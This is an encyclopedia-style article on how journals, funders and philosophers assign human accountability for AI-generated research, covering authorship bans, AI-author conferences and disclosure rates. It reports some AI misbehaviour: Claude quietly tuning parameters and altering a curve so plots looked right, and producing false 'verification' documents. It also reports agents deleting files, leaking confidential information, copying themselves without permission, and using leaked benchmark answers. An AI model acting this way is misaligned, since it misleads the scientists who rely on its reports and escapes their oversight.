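# Human accountability for AI-generated scientific claims

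## What it means to answer for a scientific claim

Human accountability for AI-generated scientific claims is the principle that people must answer for published research even when an AI system produced it, and the rules that apply this principle. Journals, research funders and regulators apply versions of it through authorship criteria, declarations of AI use, retractions, misconduct investigations, grant conditions and liability law. In medicine and engineering, they also apply it through a professional's formal approval of the work. Most of these arrangements are older than generative AI and are based on the assumption that whoever signs a piece of research did it, or supervised the people who did, and could check it. That assumption is weaker when an AI system runs a study and writes the paper, because the signer may have done little of the work and may be unable to follow parts of it.

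For a theoretical physics paper from January 2026, Harvard professor Matthew Schwartz tested whether an AI system could do a research calculation if he directed it roughly as he would direct a second-year graduate student. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when electrons and positrons collide, and one point on its distribution where the standard approximations break down. Schwartz gave text prompts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and never edited its files. In the contributions statement of *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), he credited Claude with all the calculations, the figures and the preparation of the manuscript. He conceived and directed the project, guided the AI assistants and validated the calculations. The statement ends with the declaration that he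 "is fully responsible for the scientific content and integrity of this paper".

That declaration covered a paper whose drafts had contained serious errors. *Vibe physics*, Schwartz's account of the project on Anthropic's website, describes a 20-page draft that existed after three days and soon looked professional. When he read it, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match. For one figure, Schwartz had asked for a band combining three kinds of uncertainty, but Claude dropped one as too large and then altered the curve to make it smoother. The central formula, on which every later result depended, was also wrong because Claude had carried it over unchanged from a different physical system. Schwartz needed hours to identify this error. He also had two other companies' models check the work, and in a few places all three systems missed the same terms. The project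 took two weeks and more than 110 drafts, and it worked partly because he had picked a calculation he was confident he could do himself. He would have liked to list Claude as a co-author, but the preprint server arXiv forbids it on the ground that a language model cannot take responsibility.

If a reader finds another mistake in the paper, someone has to explain how it got there, correct it, and bear any consequences. Schwartz has volunteered to do all three. A signer with less expertise or patience could have written the same declaration but been able to honour only part of it.

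### Four kinds of responsibility

Some philosophers distinguish three kinds of responsibility. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued that a well-known theory of moral responsibility, developed by T. M. Scanlon and others, merged attributability with answerability and ignored the importance of accountability. An act is attributable to a person when it expresses their choices or character. A person is answerable for a claim or act when others can properly ask for their reasons and they can give them. Others can demand that an accountable person or body explain, correct and bear consequences. The law adds liability, a duty to compensate or pay a penalty for harm, which can fall on people who were not at fault.

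These are working definitions for science, and they depart a little from Shoemaker's own. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns the evaluation of a person's character, answerability their judgment and accountability their regard for others, and someone can be responsible in one sense but not another. A journal that demands a correction is usually not assessing anyone's regard for others. Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejected the split and defended a unified account of responsibility. The dispute probably matters less for publishing than for moral philosophy, because journals, universities and courts already have separate procedures for questioning authors, correcting papers and imposing penalties. An author can satisfy one of these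 bodies while failing another.

In the physics case, the choice of problem and the decision to publish are clearly attributable to Schwartz. The faulty formula is harder to attribute to him, because he did not choose it and it reflected nothing he believed about physics. If he had published without reading it, that decision, rather than the formula, would have been attributable to him. His answerability changed over the two weeks. Before he scrutinised the uncertainty band, he could not have given a colleague the reasons for its shape, since the real reason was that Claude had tidied it, but he could once he had worked through every step. His accountability would have been the same either way, because his name was on the paper. Liability is barely relevant, as an error in the C-parameter is unlikely to injure anyone.

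In *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026) imagine an AI system that studies how much weight a roof can support and leaves out heavy snowfall. The roof collapses and kills 50 people. Liability is the pressing matter in this case, and it could fall on the people who were supposed to review the system's work, the developers who designed it, or the company that sold it. Quite possibly, none of them could explain the calculation. Resnik and his colleagues think the problem is manageable if people define human roles clearly, but concede that the legal and institutional frameworks for this are not yet clear.

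A byline can name someone who had no part in the work. *AICID*, a 2026 proposal to give AI systems that write papers their own identifiers, cites a documented case in which an AI-generated article appeared under a real researcher's name without that researcher's knowledge. As *AICID* describes it, the researcher had made none of the choices behind the article and had no reasons to offer for them, yet any reader with a question would presumably have written to the researcher first.

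The most common situation may be milder. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) begins with a scientist of the near future who assigned a project to an AI agent two weeks ago. The agent has since run the experiments, directed other agents and robots, hired a few people for tasks the robots could not do, and drafted a paper. The scientist reads the draft, likes it, makes some revisions and tells the agent to submit it. The scientist is accountable for the paper, but whether they are answerable for it depends on what they could say if a critic asked about one of the experiments.

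A scientist who publishes a claim may lack what Mirończuk (2026), in *When disclosure rules are not enough*, calls authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend it. Mirończuk argues that an author without sufficient access to the reasons behind a claim is responsible for it only in name. The standard applies to each claim in a contributor's own part of the work, and it does not require the ability to produce the result from scratch. Human science has often failed to meet any stricter standard. Schwartz points out that graduate students regularly appear on papers they cannot fully understand, and that everyone knows the principal investigator, the senior scientist in charge, is at fault when something is wrong.

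### From author to correction

A claim reaches the scientific record in stages. The authors review their own work and may immediately post it on a preprint server, which does little vetting. They then submit it to a journal or conference, where an editor decides whether to send it to peer reviewers, specialists who assess the manuscript but seldom rerun the analysis. The authors usually revise the paper in response to the reviewers' comments, and the editor then accepts or rejects it. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a case involving an AI system. The system's developers used it to help extend a method for training neural networks, verified and edited the manuscript themselves, and submitted it to ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life. Reviewers accepted it for a main conference talk, and the developers revised it again for the final version. They say that the paper was the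 work of human researchers using a tool, and that the humans remain responsible for its methods, claims, authorship and disclosure.

A claim may still be false after a journal accepts it. Other scientists may repeat the work or publish a critique, and if they find an error, the authors or the journal can correct or retract the paper. This can take years. Resnik and colleagues, who devised the example of the roof, note that scientists rarely attempt replications, partly because they lack money and partly because journals show little interest. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) proposes treating publication as a provisional judgment. The record would list a paper's publication separately from the current standing of its claims, and would link each correction to later work that relied on the contested finding. This matters more when AI agents quickly build on one another's results,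 because there is less time to find an early mistake before others depend on it.

Through all of these stages, editors, reviewers and later critics direct their questions to the authors on the byline. In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock describes responsible authorship as less a matter of composing the text than of authorizing the paper as a fair representation of the evidence, a description that suits AI-written papers rather well.

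### What AI research agents do now

An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of research with little human direction. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes such agents from assistants that work under close direction and from self-driving laboratories, which choose and run physical experiments within a set domain. By late 2026 agents can take a computational study from the question to the finished paper. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, reported five runs in which an off-the-shelf coding agent on a laptop chose its own question, did the study and revised the paper with no research input from humans. AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the level of an academic workshop. In a larger project, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks and reviewed one another's work.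 Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the studies were more rigorous than human work but introduced far fewer new concepts. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, qualifies the finding on rigour by noting that the raters were two AI models and that the agents' overall lead came entirely from one laboratory with a structured replication procedure. In September Anthropic announced that a system of 950 Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. MIT Technology Review Japan's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) reported the announcement along with doubts about casting an AI system as the discoverer when new knowledge comes from collaboration and an accumulating stock of tools.

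### The four jobs of accountability

Resnik and colleagues, in the paper on authorship, ask scientists who use agents to answer questions from other researchers and the public, share data and code, correct the record when necessary and respond to allegations of misconduct. Accountability of this sort does four jobs in science:

1. It prompts checks beforehand, because a person who expects to defend a paper has a reason to examine it first.
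2. It gives critics someone to question about the data, the methods and the reasoning.
3. It gets errors corrected, because someone has the duty and the standing to ask for a correction.
4. It allocates blame or cost when a false claim does damage.

A signature can work well for assigning blame but badly for getting claims checked. A person who has signed a hundred papers without reading them is easy to blame, but the prospect of blame evidently did not make that person check.

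Agents add most to the signer's burden in checking. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes giving groups of agents a research topic or field and getting back, within a few weeks, notes, drafts, proofs and code that the research team estimated would take them months to review. The paper also cites a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46% of those who saved time with AI spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Reading the finished manuscript may not be enough. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and US national laboratories examined 135 AI-generated papers and found integrity defects in 114, and none of the papers met every criterion the researchers had set. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI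 research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking, which in that study meant a paper deceiving its assessor into a high score with an unsupported result, but the study covered only two cases.

Critics who know who signed a paper cannot always find out the reasons for its claims. Questioning the AI system may not help. When Schwartz asked Claude to verify its formulas, it repeatedly produced "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) observes that human and AI contributions are increasingly hard to separate, and suggests attaching accountability to particular judgments that a human clearly owns. On that view, a critic needs to know who decided to exclude outliers, for example, more than who wrote the paragraph about them.

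Correction seems to be the job that needs a human least. In the first laboratory of the 936-agent experiment, Maier recounts, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Later, an agent found leaked benchmark answers in its own submission and withdrew it less than two minutes after an agent editor had warned of similar flaws elsewhere. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to a statistically non-significant 64.6%. The agents were much worse at interpreting results. Of 552 abstracts reporting null results, 68% treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect, and an agent that shares this misreading with its reviewers will not see anything to correct. A human may therefore still have to catch errors of interpretation, even if agents can correct many of the errors in arithmetic and code.

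The sharpest disagreement is over who should bear the blame and the harm when a claim is wrong. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) expects that, at least at first, the person, group or company that created a system will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. Resnik and colleagues place responsibility on the scientist who uses the system. They have some sympathy with the objection that this is harsh, since people don't usually hold a principal investigator fully responsible for a student's misdeeds. But they argue that the alternative would be morally indefensible because it leaves a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions of responsibility. The burden on others is greater than it would be with a student, because a student who fabricates data can take a share of the blame and an AI agent can't.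 The student's share then has to fall on the user, the developer or the institution, or on whoever relied on the false result.

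## Why authorship is reserved for humans

Journals settle who must answer for a paper mainly through the byline. A widely used definition of what a name on the byline means comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals adopt. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet all four of these criteria:

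1. **Contribution:** making a substantial contribution to the design of the study, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. **Drafting:** writing the paper or critically reviewing its intellectual content.
3. **Approval:** giving final approval to the version that will appear.
4. **Accountability:** agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes seeing that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

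Current AI systems can do the work that the contribution and drafting criteria describe. Claude did all the calculations in Schwartz's physics paper and prepared the manuscript, which is more than many human co-authors do. If ICMJE had only those two criteria, keeping AI systems off the byline would be hard to justify.

AI agents fail to meet two criteria for authorship, approval and accountability, which Zielinski, Winker and colleagues (2023) single out in *Chatbots, Generative AI, and Scholarly Manuscripts* on behalf of the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME). An agent can produce the words "I approve" and submit the file, but Resnik and colleagues argue that valid consent requires an autonomous moral agent who makes informed choices based on their own values. Accountability is a little less clear-cut, because agents can investigate and correct errors, as some did in the 936-agent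 experiment. But ICMJE asks for an agreement that still holds years later, and nobody can enforce one against a model its developer has withdrawn. Zielinski and colleagues add that a chatbot has no legal standing to sign a conflict-of-interest statement and no affiliation independent of its developer.

A legislature could remove one of these obstacles by giving AI systems legal standing. Resnik and colleagues take the possibility seriously because US law already treats corporations as persons for many purposes, but they argue that legal status would not settle the ethical question. In their view, a moral agent understands its duties and has an internal motivation to fulfil them, and there is too little evidence that current systems have the necessary traits, such as consciousness, a personal history or a capacity for guilt. They acknowledge that some philosophers require less. Accountability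 may also require less, because people regularly hold companies to account even though companies feel no guilt. However, a company has money to pay with and officers whom an investigator can question. An AI system has neither, and that is probably a safer basis for the ban than a theory of consciousness.

### From the 2023 statements to Section V

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and soon afterwards several published papers named it as a co-author. The World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) first recommended against this on 20 January 2023. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors and publishers, followed on 13 February. COPE (2023) reasoned that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a submission and, because they are not legal entities, cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright agreements. It also held authors "fully responsible" for their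 manuscript, including the parts an AI tool produced, and "thus liable for any breach of publication ethics". COPE cannot create legal duties, so "liable" here effectively means accountable.

ICMJE revised its authorship section in May 2023. According to the European Medical Writers Association (EMWA, 2023), the changes included guidance on how to acknowledge AI assistance. A January 2024 update covered the use of AI in peer review. In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) announced a new Section V on AI in publishing, along with revised guidance on scientific misconduct.

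Section V, the ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, opens by accepting that AI use has become "ubiquitous" and setting out principles for authors, reviewers and editors. Authors should not list or cite an AI system as an author. People remain responsible for crediting sources, obtaining permissions and making sure that AI-generated content contains no plagiarism. Editors and reviewers should not upload a manuscript to a system that may not keep it confidential unless the authors have explicitly agreed. Anyone who uses AI should disclose the tool and the purpose. The ban on AI authors is the same as in 2023, when editors were reacting to a handful of odd bylines, but Section V is written for a profession in which nearly everyone uses the tools.

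### How many journals bar AI authors

Nearly all leading medical journals that researchers have surveyed bar AI authors. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* (Kirby, Calvert and colleagues, 2026) found that 97 of the 100 top-ranked neurology journals prohibited AI authors as of July 2025. The other three had no AI policy and did not answer the researchers' emails. *Artificial intelligence in oncology publishing* (Giusti, Filetti and colleagues, 2026) found that 58 of 60 high-impact oncology journals prohibited AI authors in early 2025, while the other two had no explicit rule.

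These figures overstate how many editors have thought about the matter. Three publishers, Springer Nature, Wiley-Blackwell and Elsevier, produce 47 of the 100 neurology journals, and a publisher can set one policy for all its titles. Only 26 of the neurology journals cited COPE, 14 cited ICMJE and 10 cited WAME, the bodies that wrote the original rules. Both samples also consist of prominent medical journals, and practice elsewhere is less uniform. *Generative AI in Publishing* (Yan, Glickman and colleagues, 2026) describes an August 2026 panel of statistics and medical editors, at which a former co-editor of the *Annals of Statistics* said the journal had no AI-specific policy and relied on its general authorship standards.

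Journals that have a rule may also not be ready to enforce it. Only 21 of the 60 oncology journals specified any consequence, such as rejection or retraction, for breaking their AI policies. None of the six Wiley journals in the sample did, compared with eight of Springer Nature's 20.

Some journals go further than ICMJE. *多家期刊发布AI使用规范* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on new journal rules, reports that the journal *Vocational and Technical Education* announced in July 2026 that AI tools may not be listed as authors or any other kind of contributor. Authors must be natural persons who made a substantive academic contribution and can take responsibility for the content. The journal also refuses manuscripts that an AI tool wrote independently or that consist mainly of generated text.

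### The argument and its last step

Kaebnick, Rasmussen and colleagues, a group that includes editors of bioethics journals, identify accountability as the usual reason for the ban. Together with the conclusion that ICMJE and COPE go on to draw about people, the argument runs:

1. An author must be accountable for the paper.
2. An AI system cannot be accountable.
3. Therefore an AI system cannot be an author.
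4. Therefore the human authors are accountable for everything in the paper, including what the AI system did.

The third line follows from the first two, but the fourth does not follow from the lines before it, although ICMJE presents it as if it did. The committee explains that chatbots cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality, then continues, "Therefore, humans are responsible for any submitted material" that involved AI. It repeats this step in *Use of AI by Authors*, part of the new Section V. But the earlier lines only rule out holding chatbots responsible. Someone could accept all of them and still think that human authors are responsible only for their own parts of the paper, with either nobody or the system's developer responsible for the rest, or that the paper should not be published.

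Resnik and colleagues give the example of a three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop. The child caused the damage but is not a moral agent, so we might hold the parent responsible instead. On their account, the parent is responsible because the parent is a moral agent, had a duty to supervise the child, and helped cause the breakage by neglecting that duty. The child's lack of moral agency does not itself make the parent responsible. If the child had broken the plate despite the most careful supervision possible, the child would still not be responsible, and perhaps nobody would be.

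A ban on AI authors and a rule that humans answer for everything are separate policies, and the second needs its own defence. Resnik and colleagues discuss a proposal to let journals name AI systems as authors while humans stay answerable for the research. The argument for it is that nobody can reliably tell human text from machine text. Resnik and colleagues reject the proposal, noting that editors never accepted ghost authorship just because it was hard to detect, but it is coherent to combine AI authorship with human accountability.

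One defence appeals to consent. Nobody has to publish, and a person who submits a paper under ICMJE's criteria has agreed to be accountable for all of it. This fits Pennock's view that an author authorizes a paper more than they compose it, and also *Authorship without writing*, a preprint that compares people who use language models, under certain conditions, to senior authors who direct a project and vouch for it without writing any of it. Consent seems enough to establish accountability, since people can take on duties to correct and explain work they did not do. It can't establish answerability, because a person can agree to have reasons for a claim and still have none.

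ICMJE gives a different defence at the start of Section V, where it says people are "ultimately responsible" for accuracy because AI output can sound authoritative and still be wrong. This improves on the "therefore" in the older text because it at least explains why somebody should check. But it doesn't explain why the author should be the one to do it, and it offers little help when the author can't.

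Resnik and colleagues argue that because researchers still operate and prompt AI systems, a human should take responsibility for what the systems contribute, much as a researcher does for any other instrument. They admit that autonomy "muddies" this expectation, because a researcher may not know every decision an agent made. They also argue that someone must answer when research goes badly wrong. That is a reason to find a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person should be the user. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes an essay suggesting that institutions may need AI-validation specialists, who could be held responsible instead.

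Together, consent and control make a decent case that human authors are accountable for the whole paper, but neither shows that they are answerable for it, which editors often also want. The editors on Yan and colleagues' panel kept asking whether the named authors understood the work and could answer for every claim in it.

### Levy's objection

In *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, Levy (2024, in print 2025) grants that AI systems cannot answer for a paper but argues that scientific authorship doesn't require this, since many human authors can't do so either. On a typical paper, Levy argues, a lead author or small group can stand behind the conclusions, but a co-author who analysed the data may barely understand the hypothesis. In what Levy calls radically collaborative research, each part depends on expertise that the other contributors lack, so often no one can vouch for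 the whole. Some scientific models have developed over the years in ways that nobody can now reconstruct, so no one can answer for them or for results that depend on them. Levy adds that a great many people whom medical journals now credit as authors, including at some of ICMJE's own member journals, cannot meet ICMJE's criteria.

Levy sees three ways out:

- **Drop accountability.** Authorship would go to anyone who makes a substantial intellectual contribution. Levy thinks this might force journals to admit that AI systems can be authors and in some cases already should be.
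- **Enforce ICMJE's criteria.** Journals would exclude AI systems along with many people who now count as authors, and perhaps give those people a lesser title. A lot of important papers would have no author at all.
- **Make accountability local.** Each author would answer for their own contribution and nothing else. This would disturb current practice least, and it would still exclude AI systems, since they cannot answer even for their own part.

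Levy's argument therefore threatens the ban on AI authors less than the paper's title suggests. It is a bigger problem for the claim that humans are accountable for everything. Levy does not discuss analyses that an AI system did on its own. Under local accountability, such an analysis is no human's contribution, so nobody is accountable for it unless another rule makes someone accountable.

The objection is strongest against a demand for answerability, which ICMJE's accountability criterion may not require. The criterion requires authors to ensure that questions are "appropriately investigated and resolved". A surgeon who can't follow the statistics in a trial can do this by calling the statistician. Levy finds this weaker reading too undemanding, because a research coordinator with no part in the science could satisfy it. But authors must meet all four of ICMJE's criteria, and such a coordinator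 would fail the contribution criterion, so the weaker reading still seems defensible. Levy also doesn't count the papers for which nobody can answer, so the argument shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

ICMJE expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of the work, so an editor with a question about the statistics can usually reach the specialist co-author who did them. If an AI agent did them, there may be no such person. Levy's example of models that nobody can reconstruct shows that human science sometimes has the same problem, but that is as much a reason to worry about those models as to worry less about AI.

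### Three duties for scientists who use agents

Resnik and colleagues, whose review appeared in *Frontiers in Genetics* in October 2026, reject dropping the accountability requirement. They argue that someone must be responsible if data turn out to be irreproducible or images look fabricated, particularly where a regulator may have approved a medical product based on the data. This is a good reason to keep the requirement, but it doesn't answer Levy's factual claim that many authors already fall short of it.

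They then give scientists who use AI research agents three duties:

- **Oversight.** The scientist should stay engaged throughout the project, treat the agent as if it were a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, and expect mistakes.
- **Disclosure.** The scientist should report exactly what the agent did, along with the system's name and version.
- **Accountability.** The scientist should go on answering for the paper after publication.

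The missing step in ICMJE's argument is the scientist's duty to oversee the AI, which plays the same role as a parent's duty to watch a child. A scientist who neglected this duty helped to cause any error that followed. If the scientist supervised carefully and still missed an error, they are harder to blame but remain accountable for correcting it.

Resnik and colleagues argue that efficiency should not come at the expense of rigour or accountability, in reply to the objection that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an agent built to work alone. They cite agents that have deleted files, shared confidential information or copied themselves without permission. They accept that some routine work, such as molecular screening, might eventually need less supervision.

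Authorship is harder to assign when the agent has done nearly everything. ICMJE does not count general supervision of a research group as enough for authorship, so a person who merely oversaw an agent may not qualify either. In Fujimura's five runs, the agent chose its own question and no human had any input into the research, so apparently nobody would meet the contribution criterion. If someone submitted such a paper, ICMJE would still hold humans responsible for it, even though none of them could be an author under its criteria.

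Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. If it is too late for that, they suggest that a person might audit the data, propose another interpretation or reproduce an experiment, though they concede that this is "less than ideal". An audit would at least help the person answer critics. *Vocational and Technical Education* avoids the problem by refusing such papers. An audience member asked the editors on Yan and colleagues' panel who should get the credit if a powerful system did correct and creative research, and they had no settled answer. Two of them accepted that AI may eventually supply a major share of a paper's intellectual content, which current authorship rules can't accommodate.

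### Conferences with AI authors

The organisers of the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science (Agents4Science) reversed the usual rule that only humans can be authors. In *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), they describe AI authorship as "not only allowed but required" and argue that existing norms encourage researchers to hide how much AI did. An AI system had to be the main contributor to each paper. According to the conference's guidance for authors, humans could advise, check outputs and give feedback, but papers written entirely by AI were also welcome.

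Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the online conference, held in October 2025, received 315 submissions, of which 253 were complete. Three language models reviewed each complete paper, human experts assessed the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48, all of which listed an AI model as first author. In 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers, authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, from hypothesis to manuscript. The organisers take this difference as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input. The evidence for that is thin, because authors estimated the shares themselves and the proportion of papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7%) as among accepted papers (55.3%).

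The guidance for authors did not name anyone as accountable for a paper. When asked what would happen if an AI author made a mistake and the AI reviewers missed it, the organisers said they expected errors, would make all submissions and reviews public, and hoped the community would point out the mistakes. There was no rebuttal stage, so authors did not have to answer their reviewers.

In practice, humans answered for the papers. Authors had to complete two checklists, one on methods and ethics and one on AI involvement, and human co-authors of 14 highlighted papers presented their experiences at the event. When an automated check could not find a paper's references, the organisers posted a public notice of concern. Only about 44% of the complete submissions passed without a flagged reference, and Bianchi and colleagues concluded that human co-authors need to check references carefully. That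 makes the human co-authors responsible for the AI first author's errors. If a paper had no human contributor, a critic could presumably turn only to whoever had submitted it.

Requiring an AI author also created a new way for a byline to mislead. One expert quoted by Science Media Centre New Zealand noticed that some accepted papers reported using AI only to help with experiment design and check grammar, and called this "a bit disingenuous". Another expert, quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, had helped write New Zealand guidelines that rule out AI authors. This expert did not object to the conference as an experiment, and worried mainly that journalists or the public would mistake it for a substantive research conference.

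A later online conference, CAISc 2026 (2026), required a checklist on "Reproducibility and Responsibility" as well as one on AI involvement. For one group of problems, researchers also had to submit an artifact that a program could verify. Work on open-ended questions, whose answers no program can confirm, went to AI reviewers and then to human reviewers.

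## Rules on declaring AI use, and how often authors follow them

Journals that refuse to list AI systems as authors generally ask the human authors for a disclosure statement that names the AI tool and explains what they used it for. For a research agent, Resnik and colleagues also want authors to describe the agent's training data and to specify, for example, whether it designed the experiments or only ran them. They would put this in the methods section, where authors already describe statistical software and microscopes. They object to authors who write only that they followed the journal's ethical recommendations.

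Most leading journals now have a disclosure rule. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025; published in *PNAS* in 2026) classified the policies of 5,114 journals that rank in the top quarter of their fields. In January 2025, 3,556 of them required authors to disclose AI help with writing, 1,529 had no policy on it, 27 prohibited it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. One of the two permissive journals, the *Journal of Educational Evaluation for Health Professions*, said it does not ask for disclosure because its office cannot screen for AI use consistently.

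Journals agree less on where an AI disclosure belongs than on whether to require one. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* (Kelly, Neuner and Sabharwal, 2026) examined 32 orthopaedic and general medical journals and found that 28 of the 29 with an AI policy required disclosure. Eleven asked for the statement in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify. Fewer policies covered the uses most likely to corrupt a result, with 48% addressing the checking of AI-generated references and 41% addressing data analysis.

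Policies also conflict over language editing. According to *Use of artificial intelligence tools in the publishing process*, the publisher Frontiers requires authors to acknowledge any AI tool, but Sage exempts "assistive" tools such as Grammarly and requires disclosure only for generative ones such as ChatGPT. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), in its *Abstract Submission Guidelines* (2025) for meetings, allows authors to use AI to revise or translate their own text, but if the AI produced new text, they must disclose this in a sentence at the end of the abstract. If a researcher asks ChatGPT to correct the grammar of a paragraph, Sage's rule seems to require disclosure and AACR's does not. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar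 and spelling, and finds the criteria unclear.

Some publishers are trying to be more specific. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) describes an August revision that covers several particular uses and gives reasons for prohibiting some of them. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Research Needs a Shared Standard for AI Disclosure* (2026) calls for one standard across publishers, on the principle that researchers should be as open about AI as about any other contribution.

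### Mandatory, optional and unnecessary disclosure

*Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2025) proposes sorting AI uses into those that researchers must disclose, those they may disclose and those they need not mention. It would require disclosure only when the use is intentional and substantial. A use is intentional when a researcher directly uses AI for a specific purpose.

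- **Mandatory.** In their later paper on agents, Resnik and colleagues give analysing data or images, writing text and generating images as examples of substantial use. Handing a study to an AI research agent clearly qualifies too.
- **Optional.** The obvious candidate is help with grammar and style, which is deliberate but may leave the science unchanged. Hosseini et al. (2025), in *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, argue that compulsory disclosure of writing help is unnecessary and counterproductive. Some of them had defended compulsory disclosure in 2023.
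- **Unnecessary.** Search engines, word processors and laboratory equipment now contain AI that researchers may use without intending to. On the test of intention, nobody would have to declare it.

Sorting uses by their effect on the research makes more sense than sorting them by product, since the same chatbot can correct punctuation or fabricate a result. However, the scheme leaves authors to judge which uses are substantial, and they may have an incentive to understate their own. It also doesn't fully settle the dispute over language, because declaration is mandatory for writing text but voluntary for writing assistance. An author whose chatbot rewrote half a paragraph still has to decide which of the two it was.

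### How many authors disclose

He and Bu also counted how many papers disclosed AI use. They collected the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onwards, searched for phrases that might indicate AI use, and had a language model decide which passages declared AI help with writing. They found 76 papers with a disclosure in the methods or acknowledgements, about 0.1%. In early 2023 the rate was 0.01%, and by the first three months of 2025 it had reached 0.43%. The later figure represents fewer than 20 papers, because the sample contained only 4,513 from 2025.

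The policies seem to have made little difference. Two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, which is close to the share of all journals that had one (about 70%). AI-like text also increased at similar rates in journals with and without a policy (p = 0.72). He and Bu caution that some of the policies may have been too new to affect published papers. Disclosure rules are also unlikely to reduce AI use, since they allow it as long as authors report it.

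Evanko and Di Natale's *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* measured AI text instead of disclosures, by running a detector on material submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research's ten journals from 2021 to 2024. The detector flagged 23% of the 11,959 abstracts from 2024 and 10% of the methods sections. The share of flagged abstracts ranged from 12% to 33% across journals. Authors at institutions in English-speaking countries were less than half as likely as others to use generative AI.

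The AACR study also found that after the journals banned reviewers from using generative AI, flagged reviewer comments fell from 46 to 34 in the last quarter of 2023. Evanko and Di Natale describe this as a drop of more than 50%, but by their counts it was 26%. The ban seems to have deterred reviewers only briefly. The number then began rising again, and in 2024 the detector flagged 348 of 7,211 comments, or 4.8%.

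The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, has required every submitting author to answer a question about AI use since 2023. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) covers 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of its journals between September 2023 and May 2025. Authors declared AI use for 2,257 of them, or 2.7%, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2%. Half of the declared uses were for language and editing, 11.8% for data analysis and 8.2% for drafting. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a repost of a MedPage Today story, reports a later figure of 3.3% for more than 105,000 manuscripts and says the rate reached 6.0% by the end of October 2025.

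Other journals that ask authors about AI use have similar disclosure rates. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to BMJ Group journals in 2024, where the question was also compulsory. The paper contrasts this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. The surveys asked about research in general, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the large difference suggests underreporting.

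Reviewers declare AI use even less often than authors do. Science Editor (2025) reports that 0.7% of JAMA Network reviewers said they had used AI between July 2023 and March 2025. The network forbids reviewers from putting any part of a manuscript into a chatbot, so a reviewer who declares AI use may be admitting to breaking that rule.

### Why the disclosure rates differ

A compulsory question about AI use gets answers from authors who would never have thought to write a statement, but those answers may not be published. A text search finds only published statements, and only if they are in the sections searched and use wording the search can detect.

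The two methods can be roughly compared at one journal, *JAMA Network Open*. Its authors declared AI use for 4.1% of submissions. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 (0.2%) of 7,251 articles that the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025 reported in their acknowledgements that a language model had been used for writing. Some of this twentyfold difference has innocent causes. About half of the period came before the compulsory question, and the search left out AI help with code and figures. Declarations were also more common among JAMA Network manuscripts that editors rejected or authors withdrew before review. These causes probably don't explain the whole difference, and some authors may have ticked a box without adding a statement to the paper.

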